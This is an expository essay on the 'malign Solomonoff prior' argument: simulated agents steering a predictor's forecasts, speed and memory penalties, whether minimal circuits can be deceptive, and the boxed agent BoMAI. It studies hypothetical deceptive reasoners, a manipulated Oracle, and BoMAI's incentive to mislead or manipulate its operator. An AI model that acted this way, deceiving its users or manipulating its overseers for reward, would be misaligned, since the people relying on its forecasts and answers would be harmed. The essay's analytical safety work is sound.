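Most of these conditions carry the same kind of penalty as the 10 bits for one civilization in a thousand. If one simple universe in a million met them all, the agents' total penalty for them would be 20 bits. With so many conditions, the total could be large, but a long list of likely conditions can carry a smaller penalty than a single improbable one.

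Wyeth reduces the question to whether Adversaria's laws take more bits than a pointer to our planet and the predictor on it. He finds the answer unclear, but gives a reason to think the pointer can't be much longer. Adversaria is full of intelligent life, so intelligence should have a short description given its laws. A program could use that description to find the intelligent observers in Predictoria, and would then need few more bits to locate the predictor. The exact number depends on the length of the code that turns a universe full of living things into a usable test for intelligence, which nobody has estimated. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, that Adversaria would not outweigh the alternatives by much, and that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

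Determining whether agents outweigh the intended hypothesis would require fixing a universal machine and comparing three lengths on it. The first is the combined length of specifying a universe, a channel and a motive, taking into account every program in which agents succeed. The second is u, the number of bits saved by considering only data that matter, a saving the intended hypothesis forgoes. The third is the length of the honest program that makes the same saving. The agents dominate only if the first length is the smallest, and the prior is malign only if enough of the agents are dishonest. A reader of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* asked for something close to this, a count of the short programs that contain scheming civilizations and of those that contain users of the prior, and noted that none of the objections and replies provides it. Exhaustive search won't provide it either,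 because there are about 3 × 10^38 programs of 128 bits, the length Xu allows. The honest program may be the easiest place to start, because any working version would put an upper limit on the length needed. Cohen guessed 30 bits but said he didn't know how to write the program.

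## Could such agents know what to predict, and would data expose them?

A count of programs would show how much weight the simulated agents start with, but not whether they could use it. To steer an important prediction, they have to work out who is using the prior, what data that user has seen and which answer would serve their own goals. Their hypothesis also has to keep its weight as the user makes more observations, and most attempts to influence predictions would reduce that weight.

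### Agents can't compute the prior they want to influence

In an August 2024 post listed in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* index, the blogger nostalgebraist asked how the agents could learn any of this. Simulated agents live inside programs, so they can do only what programs can do. No program can compute the universal prior, so the agents can neither calculate it nor simulate anyone who does.

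Christiano and Xu describe agents searching other universes for people who use the prior. The agents can't simulate a universe where people have the real prior, because that universe isn't computable. People in a computable universe must use a computable substitute, and nobody has shown that weight in the real prior gives the agents any influence over the substitute.

Nostalgebraist gives two reasons to doubt this. The first is speed. To see what the stand-in will predict, the agents would have to simulate a universe whose inhabitants run it. The stand-in runs many programs, and the agents can affect its predictions only if one of those programs is their own universe. Their simulation therefore contains a copy of their universe, which contains a copy of the simulation, and so on, with each copy running more slowly than the one around it. Suppose the first copy runs a thousand times slower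 than the original, and the stand-in reads the agents' message when the copy is 10 billion years old. The agents would see this only when their own universe was 10 trillion years old, far too late to write the message.

He concedes that the agents could guess instead, since users who have read a channel once will probably read it again. But the agents also need to know which answer they would prefer, which requires forecasting the user's world over an extremely long period.

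The second reason is that practical predictors favor fast programs. Someone with a decision to make can't wait for a program to simulate a whole universe before it prints anything. A practical predictor would therefore give the agents' universe little weight, however short its program is. Nostalgebraist concludes that the agents can't understand the universal prior well enough to use their influence over it, and can't influence the methods they can understand.

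Charlie Steiner proposed a way around the first half of this dilemma in 2022. He imagined a universe that is computable except for one device, an oracle that returns values of the Solomonoff prior. The agents simulate this universe until someone is about to use the oracle. Everything up to that point is computable, so they can read the user's data, copy it into their own world and add the continuation they want.

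The agents can't compute the oracle's answer, but they can continue the simulation separately for each answer it might give. A 10-bit answer creates 1,024 branches, and specifying the right one adds 10 bits to the agents' hypothesis. The intended hypothesis also needs 10 more bits to specify the answer, since no program can compute it. Steiner's method seems to work, but only against users who have an oracle.

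### Knowing enough to interfere

A reader replied to nostalgebraist that people often manipulate processes they couldn't reproduce. If a government asks ten experts for advice, one of them can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and where the other nine are weak, without recreating the government and the experts to test the guess. The reader also denied that every good predictor favors fast programs, since physicists accept theories whose consequences take an enormous amount of computation to work out. On this view, it is reasonable to start by assuming that the agents approximate the prior well, then work out what follows and correct for the differences later.

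Nostalgebraist answered that this works only for some idealisations. An engineer who ignores air's viscosity because it is very small will get the forces on an aircraft's wing badly wrong, because any viscosity at all produces a thin layer of slow air along the wing, and the forces depend on that layer. He suspects that assuming the agents know the prior exactly is a mistake of this kind. If they know it exactly, they are studying the same prior that contains them. But if they only approximate it, their approximation contains agents with a cruder approximation, who study agents with a still cruder one, and what happens at each level depends on the level below. He didn't know whether such a series converges. He also pointed out that although a program can approach the prior in the limit, nobody can compute how close it has come at any given time, so its estimates may still be badly wrong when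 the agents need them.

The reader agreed that the malign-prior argument would fail if nostalgebraist were right on this point. But chess programs face a similar regress, since each player has to consider what the other expects, and a program can play well even if it assumes random moves at the deeper levels.

Another reader considered agents with a reflective oracle. This device answers questions about programs, including programs that can consult it, and answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. If the agents look up their own future message and then send the opposite, the only consistent forecast is a coin toss, so this reader expected the messages to be noise. The first reader replied that many situations are less contradictory. For example, if the agents have 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent with the forecast, the forecast has narrowed the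 choice by 99 bits. Neither reader had a formal model, though both thought one was needed.

The agents may have more trouble with accuracy than with finding users. In an earlier exchange, Christiano said that the hardest cases for them are probably those in which an exact simulation of history predicts significantly better, since such simulations take a lot of computation. If the agents give each bit of the user's record a probability of 99% where the intended hypothesis gives it 100%, they lose about 0.0145 bits each time. A 30-bit lead is then gone after about 2,100 observations, which a camera can record in a fraction of a second. Christiano accepted that such losses could make the prior harmless once it has been updated on real data, but said that an AI which only reasons about the prior lacks this protection, because it can't check the historical details any better than the agents can.

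*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* treats the computation agents need as roughly fixed, so that they could spread it over many users, and notes that some universes have far more computing power than others. It also suggests that a user could increase the computation needed by letting very precise historical data determine which universal machine defines the prior. Agents without enough computing power to simulate that history would not know which version of the prior to target, and would lose the advantage of the anthropic update.

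Nostalgebraist's objection is strong against any predictor that has to answer on time. It is weaker against the ideal prior, because the agents might know enough about the prior even though they can't know everything about it. How much they need to know depends on how exactly they must reproduce the record, and nobody has worked that out.

### What enough data would remove

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that even very capable agents would lose their influence given enough data. In the long run, Solomonoff induction predicts as well as any computable predictor in any computable world. Whenever agents sacrifice accuracy for influence, their hypothesis loses weight to a more accurate one.

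Even mild distortion reduces the agents' lead. If they claim a 60% chance for an event that happens half the time, they lose about 0.03 bits per claim on average, so a 30-bit lead lasts for about a thousand such claims. Wentworth concedes that nobody can compute how much data is enough in a particular case.

He also notes that the guarantee doesn't cover worlds that contain a Solomonoff inductor or react to its output, as the drivers in the fuel-shortage example do. He infers that the danger lies in these environments, not in the prior. Researchers already need a better theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict, and he expects malign agents to stop being a problem once that theory exists.

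Christiano replied that the danger requires only that some important decisions get no feedback and that the agents can recognise those decisions. The agents then predict accurately everywhere else and lose nothing. As far as he could see, replacing the inductor with one built on a reflective oracle would leave the problem unchanged.

Christiano seems to be right. In the two-hypothesis example, the predictor is outside a computable world that never reacts to it, and it still makes a confident error after any number of correct predictions. Wentworth's theorem guarantees that hypotheses lose weight for errors that observation exposes, but not that observation exposes those errors before the decision.

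Readers of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* had a similar dispute about a computable version of the method, which runs only programs below a fixed length and running time. One reader defended this version by pointing out that it has the same kind of error bound. A critic answered that a hypothesis with its own goals could stay well within the bound by saving its few false predictions for the moments that best served those goals. The critic said they might pay $400 for a post showing otherwise.

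The critic also mentioned false predictions about options that the user is unlikely to choose. Suppose a government asks what will happen if it signs a treaty and if it refuses. If the predictor falsely predicts that signing leads to war, the government refuses, and nothing it observes afterwards contradicts the prediction. The threat of hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior goes untested in the same way.

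Waiting for the right moment to interfere doesn't make a program longer, but it does have a drawback. Different programs lead to interference at different moments, and each moment that passes normally eliminates the programs that predicted interference then. Wyeth argues that the moments worth waiting for have short descriptions, and that there can't be many such moments. At most about a million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer. The predictor should therefore eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind.

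Wei Dai answers that the simulators can abandon each simulation after interfering in it and start another from the undisturbed history, so that the simulations' combined weight never falls. But the later simulations were among the hypotheses from the start, and eliminating some simulations can't add weight to the others before normalisation, so their combined weight can only fall, though perhaps very slowly. Wyeth accepts that fear of interference could affect predictions for many years, especially around important decisions.

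### What kind of feedback is needed

Wentworth thought Christiano's point about feedback was closer to the central issue than his own review was. But he denied that the user has to suffer a catastrophe to get that feedback, because what matters is being able to tell which answer is correct. If people can do that for every type of question the agents could recognise, they can assemble suitable training data and eliminate the bad hypotheses before relying on any output.

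Christiano replied that people also have to find the relevant inputs. They might do so in advance through adversarial training, which means searching for cases that would make the system fail and training it on them. Otherwise the first such input arrives when the system is already in use, and knowing afterwards what it should have done may be no help. The two requirements give three cases:

| Can people judge the answer? | Can they find the relevant inputs in advance? | What happens |
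|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Training eliminates hypotheses that fail on those inputs |
| Yes | No | The first failure exposes the hypothesis, but the damage may be permanent |
| No | Either | The agents can give false answers without losing weight |

The first case is harder to achieve than it looks, because the test has to resemble real use in every respect the agents could notice. Agents who have simulated the user's history may know which inputs are tests. But Christiano agreed that a malign prior doesn't matter much if feedback comes on every important decision and the user has time to recover from a mistake.

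### Would rival agents cancel out?

Agents in different universes will want different things. For any given decision, about as many groups might push one way as the other. If they foresee this, they will expect to achieve nothing and won't try.

Xu doubts that the weights would balance. A universe that takes 10 bits fewer to specify than the next simplest has about a thousand times as much weight, so agents in the simplest universe may prevail whatever agents in the others want. Groups with different values may also care about different decisions.

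Xu suggests that even a hundred groups of equal weight could share their influence if each acted with a probability of 1% and otherwise did nothing. This is somewhat wasteful if they draw lots independently, because exactly one group would act about 37% of the time, none would act another 37%, and two or more would collide the remaining 26%. A shared lottery would be better, but the groups can't communicate to arrange one. They would have to rely on acausal trade, in which each party does its share because it predicts that the others are reasoning the same way.

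Wyeth suspects that this would be difficult, because agents in computable universes can't compute the prior they are competing over and may struggle to reason about one another. Christiano expects them to agree on compromise values, though he calls this a minority view. He also argues that too many manipulators would reduce the reward for each, so some would give up, but only once manipulators already had most of the weight.

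Matolcsi thinks that all simulators would like us to hand power to an AI that estimates what simulators in general want and then provides it. Readers objected that a simulation is compatible with almost any goal of its makers, so we can't learn anything about what they want from being in one. Matolcsi replied that an AI with enough computing power could run its own simulations and learn at least a little about which goals are common, and that a little would be enough. This is possible, but the AI would need to know a lot about civilizations it can never observe.

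Even if the agents' influences cancelled out, the forecast would still be wrong. Suppose the intended hypothesis gives a 99% probability that a bridge will hold, and the agents outweigh it by 1,000 to 1. If half of their weight is on the bridge certainly holding and half on it certainly collapsing, the forecast is about 50%. Neither group gets what it wanted, but the user still loses a good forecast. The cancellation argument therefore helps only if the prospect of cancellation discourages the agents from trying to influence the forecast.

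### Is the predictor wrong to think it is in a simulation?

If the universal prior were right to take simulators seriously, their influence on its predictions would not be an attack. Wyeth gave up this defense because a Solomonoff inductor assigns too little probability to receiving its data through a robot's sensors. Under the prior, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star. We know that anything that makes inferences about our universe is a physical part of it, so we have much less to explain about where our data comes from.

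Wyeth compares the mistake to an argument for God: you were unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the world and takes a personal interest in you. He believes Solomonoff induction would give this argument more weight than we should.

*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, which Matolcsi published in November 2024, describes a predictor that reaches the same conclusion without this mistake. Humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent system that honestly predicts what people will observe. A neighboring alien civilization demands territory. Humanity asks how likely its President is to approve of the outcome in ten years' time if it goes to war, and if it gives in. By ordinary reasoning, war would turn out better. The Oracle, however, reasons as follows:

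1. Simulating an Oracle at a decisive moment is cheap, so there may be millions of simulated Oracles for every real one.
2. The likely purpose of such simulations is to influence real Oracles, which can't tell that they are real.
3. The aliens' values are more common among civilizations than human values are, so the simulators probably favor the aliens.
4. They will therefore show a simulated Oracle an approving President if it recommends giving in, and a disapproving one if it recommends war.

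So the Oracle predicts approval for giving in, and humanity gives up the territory.

Matolcsi denies that the Oracle has made an elementary error. If there are a million simulations for each real case, its forecast is wrong in only one case in a million and one. But that is the real case, the only one in which anyone loses real territory. One reader called such an Oracle defective because it works well only in simulated worlds. It is defective by its makers' standard, but it did predict its own observations, which is what they had asked it to do.

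Matolcsi finds two causes of the failure. One is that the Oracle and the humans have different evidence about where they are. A farmer whose land goes to the aliens can argue that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to fool an Oracle. The Oracle replies that it has heard him speak only one sentence, and that the simulation may include nothing else of him.

The other cause, which Matolcsi considers more important, is that the humans asked for a probability when they cared about consequences. Suppose there are a million simulations for each real case, but a real decision affects a trillion times as much as a simulated one. The real case then matters a million times more than all the simulations together. Someone who weighs decisions by their consequences should act almost entirely as if the world were real, even while believing it probably isn't.

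Matolcsi concludes that the formal details of the Solomonoff prior, such as computability and short descriptions, are a distraction, because the simulators could live in a universe much like ours and run more simulations. The Oracle needs only reasonable guesses about what exists, so this version also avoids nostalgebraist's objection.

Unlike the original argument, the simpler one requires that large numbers of simulations actually exist, or at least that there are good reasons to believe they do. The original doesn't require this because the Solomonoff prior gives weight to every program, whether or not anything like it exists. Correcting the mistake that Wyeth describes would therefore weaken Christiano's argument and leave Matolcsi's largely intact.

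### Refusing to be influenced

One reader of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggested that the whole problem may come from bad decision theory. If the agents act only in the hope of changing someone's decision, they have no reason to try with a person who would never give in. The probability that agents are simulating you therefore depends on how you would respond, and it should be close to zero if you would ignore them.

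Another reader objected that any decision theory needs beliefs about the situation, and the prior supplies them. When an agent holds a malign hypothesis, its model of the world starts to predict that most of its options lead to disaster, and this doesn't feel like an attack to the agent. The two couldn't agree on what it would mean for an agent to disregard its own model.

A firm refusal can deter threats and bribes, which work only if the victim recognises them and gives in. It doesn't protect against a forecast that is simply false. If a doctor's predictor gives a false forecast that a drug is safe, there is no demand for the doctor to refuse. A Solomonoff inductor also makes no decisions, so whoever uses its forecasts would need the better decision theory.

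Christiano favors an approach like Matolcsi's, in which an AI chooses actions by their effects on what it values and uses Solomonoff induction only to find those effects. Malign hypotheses might then dominate its predictions about its own experiences without dominating its choices. But the AI has to know what it values. If it must learn this by observing a human, the simulators behind the malign hypotheses can interfere with what it learns. In one reply to Christiano, a hypothetical AI concludes that the person it is studying is a "muman", a creature that only pretends to be human and really has the simulators' values.

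Nostalgebraist offers a reason why nobody might attempt such manipulation. Suppose everyone lives inside some program and uses the universal prior to work out which one. Then any civilization that wants to manipulate others could also be manipulated itself. Civilizations that reason alike would all be better off if none of them interfered, so none would.

Xu describes a related outcome in which everyone distrusts the prior, nobody uses it, and there is nothing to gain by influencing it. Both outcomes depend on there being few naive users. Xu makes an exception for a civilization with enough computing power to start relying on a close approximation as soon as someone thought of the prior.

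### When the argument still applies

Steiner began his 2022 analysis expecting to show that the prior isn't malign, and ended up about 85% confident that it is. In his comparison, the agents' advantage depends on how rarely anyone uses the prior. The intended hypothesis must specify the user's computer among all similar computers in its universe, while the agents only have to specify it among those that consult an oracle. If there are a trillion similar computers and only one ever consults an oracle, the agents save 40 bits. If all of them do, the agents save nothing and probably lose to the intended hypothesis. Even then, a user who stands out, such as the first person in the universe to base a crucial decision on an oracle, has a short description and remains at risk.

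Steiner nevertheless calls the result mostly a curiosity, because nobody has an oracle. Real approximations, such as neural networks of fixed size, don't run universes that require more computation than they have. A system that tried to reason about the agents abstractly would find it hard to work out what they want. He regards goal-directed subsystems in neural networks as a separate problem, because they would arise from the usefulness of pursuing goals for the task, whereas the agents in the prior get their power from vast amounts of computation.

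If hypotheses containing agents do have enough weight, the argument still needs the following:

- The predictor gives slow universes with short programs nearly their full weight, or reasons about them well enough to reach the same predictions.
- The agents can reproduce the user's record almost perfectly and work out which answer they want, although they can't compute the prior.
- The user makes an important decision on which feedback never comes or comes too late, and the agents can recognise it.
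- The agents expect to gain something despite their rivals, either because one group dominates or because they can coordinate.
- The user acts on the forecast as it stands, without weighing how much depends on each possibility, and the agents can foresee this.

Christiano concedes that a malign universal prior probably won't matter much in practice, and Xu and Matolcsi make similar concessions. Christiano's reason is that the danger arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents inside its hypotheses, a situation to avoid anyway. A predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its computing power very badly, and deleting the hypothesis would make the predictor even weaker.

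Kosoy disagreed, because a predictor doesn't have to run the agents. It can infer what they would do by reasoning about them in general terms, and this needn't waste anything. Christiano granted that this would be less pathological, but he still thought it a bad way to learn about the world. In his view, a good predictor would directly apply whatever those agents have understood.

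## Penalising hypotheses that compute too much

The Solomonoff prior depends on a program's length but not on its running time. A program that needs 10^100 steps before it prints anything keeps its full weight, which gives simulated agents all the time they need to evolve, study the user and make plans. The most direct repair is to reduce the weight of programs that compute a lot. This also makes the prior computable, but it weakens the error bound, and whether it removes the agents depends on how large the penalty is and what it applies to.

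### Speed priors and cut-offs

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *speed prior* in 2002. It comes from a schedule for running every program. In phase i, each program of length L, up to i bits, runs for 2^(i-L) steps, so a program one bit longer gets half the time. Later phases count for less. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that the result, up to a constant factor, is

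S_Fast(x) = the sum of 2^(-2 × length(p)) / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Length counts twice because a longer program both has less weight and finishes in a later phase. They propose a variant that counts it once:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) / t(p, x).

Under S_Kt, a program's penalty in bits is its length plus the logarithm of its running time, so doubling the running time adds the same penalty as making the program one bit longer.

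The dominance argument still works, but it gives a weaker bound. If a program of L bits prints the sequence x in t steps, S_Kt(x) is at least 2^-L / t, so the total log loss is at most L + log2 t bits. For a 1,000-bit program that prints n bits in n² steps, the bound is 1,000 + 2 log2 n, or about 1,040 bits after a million observations. M's bound would stay near 1,000 bits for any number of observations. Because the new bound keeps growing, it no longer implies that serious errors eventually stop, only that they become rare.

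Filan and colleagues extend the result to any probabilistic source whose probabilities one can estimate in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n). If a predictor that knows the source makes E errors in expectation, S_Kt makes at most 2D + 2√(E × D) more errors, where D grows like log n. For Schmidhuber's own prior, they could prove a logarithmic bound only for deterministic sequences.

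Both priors are computable but hardly practical, since the algorithms that Filan and colleagues give take exponential time for S_Fast and doubly exponential time for S_Kt. Putnam's argument shows that polynomial time is impossible. If a program could approximate S_Kt in polynomial time, its diagonal sequence could also be computed in polynomial time. The predictor would get every bit of that sequence wrong, but the theorem allows only about log n errors.

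A simpler approach is a hard cut-off, which keeps only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per prediction and weights them by length as before. The original bound still holds, with no logarithmic term, for every predictor within these limits, but there is no guarantee for anything outside them. Running all the programs takes up to about 2^l × t steps per prediction. Vladimir Vovk showed in 1989 that one can improve on this by letting the length limit grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, n, since there are only about n^c programs of c × log2 n bits. Filan and colleagues object that the user must still choose these limits in advance, and that the predictor may fail on a source that needs slightly more steps than the limits allow.

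### A short slow program against a long fast one

In the first section's example, the intended hypothesis is 1,000 bits long and its rival is 970. Suppose the intended hypothesis needs 2^60 steps to reproduce the record, and the rival, which computes a universe with agents in it, needs 2^120.

| Prior | Cost of the intended hypothesis | Cost of the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 1,000 | 970 | Rival ahead by 30 bits |
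| S_Kt | 1,000 + 60 = 1,060 | 970 + 120 = 1,090 | Intended ahead by 30 bits |
| S_Fast | 2,000 + 60 = 2,060 | 1,940 + 120 = 2,060 | About even |
| Cut-off at 2^80 steps | 1,000 | Excluded | Only the intended remains |
| Cut-off at 2^130 steps | 1,000 | 970 | Rival ahead by 30 bits |
| Cut-off at 2^50 steps | Excluded | Excluded | Neither remains |

A cut-off rules out the rival and keeps the intended hypothesis if it falls between their running times, and is useless or harmful otherwise. The speed priors don't depend on where a cut-off falls, but their penalty is mild. Under S_Kt, the rival has to be a billion times slower than the intended hypothesis to lose a 30-bit lead, and even a running time of 10^100 steps adds a penalty of only 332 bits. Schmidhuber's version is even milder towards short programs, because it doubles the rival's advantage in length.

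The penalty also depends on total running time. The rival computes the early history of the agents' universe only once, so that computation matters less as the record grows. If the record became so long that the intended hypothesis also needed 2^120 steps, the rival would regain most of its lead.

### Why agents should be slow, and how they might not be

The agents' plan adds nothing to the length of their program, but carrying it out takes time. The program has to compute a universe until life evolves and learns to send messages. The agents must then predict the user's data on computers that are part of the computed world.

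Cohen used this idea in an algorithm he posted in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). In the discussion under the post, he was 97% confident that going through such agents would at least double the running time, and 75% confident that the slowdown would be egregious. Under S_Kt, doubling the running time adds only a one-bit penalty, so a speed prior of that kind needs the slowdown to be egregious.

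The intended hypothesis is slow too if it computes our universe from the Big Bang. A time penalty would favor local models, which describe only the camera, the room and the people in it. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, agrees that this would be desirable, but in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017) she doubts that a speed prior would achieve it. Her example is the hypothesis that the user lives on a "zoo" Earth, a real planet that aliens have stocked and arranged to resemble the original so that they can control what its predictors observe. A program can be short and fast and still account for this possibility, because it can reason abstractly about how likely the Earth is to be a zoo and what the aliens would want, without computing the aliens' universe.

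One reader asked how the program could know what the aliens would send without simulating them, and why a controlled Earth should ever get more weight than an uncontrolled one. Not simulating the aliens limits how precisely an abstract reasoner can foresee their message, but a rough guess about one decisive bit may be enough. Until that bit, the reasoner can predict the record with the same fast local model that an honest hypothesis would use. If thinking about aliens takes as long as the rest of its work, its running time doubles and the speed penalty halves its prior weight. The penalty would therefore do little to stop it, though it still has to be shorter than the honest hypothesis to begin with, which Taylor doesn't show.

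### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

A much stricter penalty would leave no room for computation that the task doesn't need. Christiano's *Open question* (2018) asks whether it would be strict enough to exclude a "daemon", his term for a goal-directed reasoner that predicts well only because that serves its own ends. The question is whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a task can be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, so the number of gates measures all the work it does. The reason for hoping that the smallest circuit can't be a daemon is that a daemon has to work out the right answer and then also whether to give it. Removing the gates that do the second job would leave a smaller circuit that performs just as well.

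One reader answered with a counterexample. The task is to predict what Christiano would say about a question after thinking for n steps, for any n up to k. The obvious circuit chains k copies of a one-step simulator and adds a selector that reads the answer after step n. A smaller circuit omits the selector and always reads the answer after step k. It still gets every training question right if the simulated Christiano keeps his step-n answer through the extra steps. On other questions, he can use those steps as he likes. The task already requires simulating a person, but favouring the smaller circuit gives him the freedom to mislead.

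Evan Hubinger, who worked on the question at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, gave a more general argument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a wide range of tasks, and find the smallest circuit that reaches a given average performance over all of them.
2. If the tasks are too varied for the circuit to store a solution to each, the smallest circuit may contain a search, which looks for a policy that does well on whatever task it receives.
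3. This search selects policies for performance. It doesn't select them for being small or fast, so the policy it finds may contain the surplus reasoning that a minimal circuit was supposed to lack.
4. If the search finds a deceptive policy for even one task, the whole circuit is deceptive on that task, although it is minimal for the range. One can then construct a task whose smallest solution is deceptive.

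The argument assumes that searching takes fewer gates than any other solution, and that an unrestricted search sometimes finds a deceptive policy. The formal step adds no evidence for either assumption, and would work as well for any property other than deception that the circuit has on some task. Critics deny that search is the smallest solution to the tasks people now train neural networks on. Ordinary training also fixes the size of the network in advance, so it doesn't minimise circuit size.

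If both assumptions hold, penalising the outer program's computation doesn't make the inner policy use computation sparingly. The designer would have to impose the penalty at every level, and nothing makes the search inside the circuit apply it. Taylor reports Christiano's suggestion that neural networks are probably safe if no two of their connections share a parameter. Each additional step of computation then needs its own correctly set parameters, which amounts to a severe penalty on computation. But such a network cannot learn a rule once and apply it everywhere, so it loses much of what makes short programs good predictors.

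### Losing the true physics

A strict limit can also exclude the true hypothesis. As Dai pointed out in the discussion of Cohen's algorithm, the known ways of simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer take exponential time. A direct simulation of 1,000 interacting two-state particles tracks up to 2^1,000 numbers. S_Kt penalises that by around 1,000 bits, and a room contains far more particles. The speed prior's guarantee covers sources that one can estimate in polynomial time, so it may not cover our world.

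The predictor would then have to rely on approximations, and Christiano argues that this helps the agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exact laws take 1,000 bits to write down but are far too slow to run, and that a fast and accurate approximation, with all its shortcuts and special cases, takes 100,000. Chemistry and weather forecasting work like this. A program without a reasoner has to contain the whole approximation, but one that contains the laws and a 5,000-bit scientist can derive it, and so needs only 6,000 bits. Without a time limit, the exact laws would win easily. The penalty rules out running them directly, which creates the gap between direct and indirect specification that favours opaque reasoners.

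Dai illustrates the same point with a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence with some reason to go there, because a program that listed solutions to all the problems on the way would be much longer.

Cohen replied that a program without agents can use a similar trick by stating the laws and adding an instruction to find the best approximation that runs within a certain number of steps. This takes only slightly more bits than the laws themselves, and the search runs only once. Christiano asked which search procedure would be both short and fast enough without being a goal-directed reasoner. Cohen expects that one exists, since many of the most useful algorithms people have discovered have short descriptions, but he had no complete candidate. This is the same disagreement as the one about the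 honest program, except that it now also involves running time.

A limited predictor can also stay close to the ideal on average and still make the rare large errors described in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. A time limit that barely matters for typical sequences could therefore still do great damage in our world.

### Penalising memory in a sealed room

The fullest formal attempt at such a repair penalises memory instead of time. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room where a human operator reads its messages and enters rewards. It works in episodes and tries to maximise only the reward in the current one. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps, so nothing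 it causes outside the room can increase its reward for the current episode.

But BoMAI has to believe this. Two models of the world may fit its experience equally well. In one, the reward is the number the operator enters, and in the other it is the number stored in a certain memory cell. The models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the cell. An agent that held the second model might believe that changing the cell would raise its reward even after the episode ended, and so persuade the operator to go out and have someone change it. The prior has to favor the first model before anyone tests which is right.

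Each model is a machine with two working memories, one unlimited and one with ℓ cells. During an episode, the machine can't move along the unlimited memory, so it must work out observations and rewards in the small one. Between episodes, it can use both but can't output anything. A model of the first kind can wait until after the episode to compute what happened in the outside world. A model of the second kind must compute the outside world's response before it can output the reward, so it has to fit that computation into the ℓ cells.

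The prior gives a model a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 1/1024, each extra cell costs 10 bits. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the full formula:

weight ∝ β^(ℓ + log2 S) / (S² × N_S),

where S is the number of internal states of the machine and N_S the number of machines with that many states. The states are in the exponent because a machine could otherwise use them as extra memory.

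Cohen chose this design partly because his proofs need the true environment to keep some positive weight, and the ordinary speed prior gives every infinite sequence probability zero, as the total running time grows without limit. The memory limit applies to each episode separately, so a model can run for ever without a growing penalty. BoMAI also plans with only the most probable model, so a hypothesis has no influence unless it is the most probable. Cohen thought that in a mixture, agents with a combined share of a tenth or even a fiftieth might be able to take over.

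### What the theorem assumes

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the reward it predicts corresponds to something in the real world that doesn't depend on outside effects of the current episode's actions. Their theorem states that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof has three steps:

1. BoMAI's leading model eventually becomes almost perfectly accurate about what will happen under its own policy.
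2. Treat all models that need more memory than the true one as a single rival. The probability that this rival's fit to the data ever beats the truth's by a factor of c is at most 1/c. A small enough β gives the truth a head start larger than c, so the rival probably never keeps returning to the lead.
3. By assumption, every model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one. Such models therefore drop out for good.

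The third step contains the *Space Requirements Assumption*, on which the safety result depends. The intuition is that modelling the room and the outside world together takes more memory than modelling the room alone.

Cohen and colleagues ran a small check of the general idea. For each of ten standard test environments for learning agents, they found the smallest neural network with an above-average score on a public leaderboard, and compared the width of its widest layer with the number of variables in the environment. Widths ranged from 8 units for an environment with 3 variables to 1,600 for one with 24, but for another environment with 24 variables the width was only 400. The check also compares unrelated environments, while the assumption is about adding an outside world to one room. Cohen and colleagues present the check only as a sign that the assumption is testable.

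A harder problem for the assumption is that the prior does not penalise computation between episodes. A model could use the unlimited memory to run a universe of agents, provided that whatever they need during the next episode fits into the ℓ cells. The agents could evolve and plan without penalty, so the assumption alone has to exclude them. The operator also complicates matters, because a good model of a person in the room includes that person's expectations about what is outside. David Krueger, an AI researcher, raised this against an earlier version, and Cohen granted that some of the computation might help model both the operator and the outside world.

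### What Dai and Christiano changed

Cohen paid Christiano $90 for finding a flaw in the original prior. That prior reduced a model's weight by a factor of β for each step the model was allowed per episode, but measured its simplicity by the shortest program that could write it down, and ignored how long that program ran. A program could therefore work out the right response to every possible action in the first N episodes and write a model that looked them up. This added few bits and avoided nearly all of the penalty. Christiano estimated that the true physics would need at least 10^15 steps, which with β = 0.999 means a penalty of about 1.4 trillion bits. The true physics would outweigh the lookup table only once N was too large for any program of about that length to print. Cohen agreed and changed the prior, then replaced it with the memory penalty.

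He also accepted that he couldn't rule out a period when hypotheses containing agents dominated the original version. He put the chance of this at about one in five, which he conceded was far too high. Dai won the largest prize, $120, for arguing that a program containing aliens who predict accurately might be shorter than the prediction method itself.

Two other objections applied even if BoMAI's model was benign. BoMAI earns reward for answers that convince the operator, and Christiano and Dai both pointed out that these need not be correct. Dai's example is a patient who asks whether the symptoms call for emergency treatment. BoMAI would say no, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and end the rewards. It might also manipulate the operator's mind. Cohen kept the design but replaced "benign" with "unambitious" in the title, and the published papers acknowledge that BoMAI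 has an incentive to be convincing. He argued that such failures would not be catastrophic, so people could correct them by trial and error. Dai was less sure, because an operator might leave the room with a persuasive and harmful idea and spread it.

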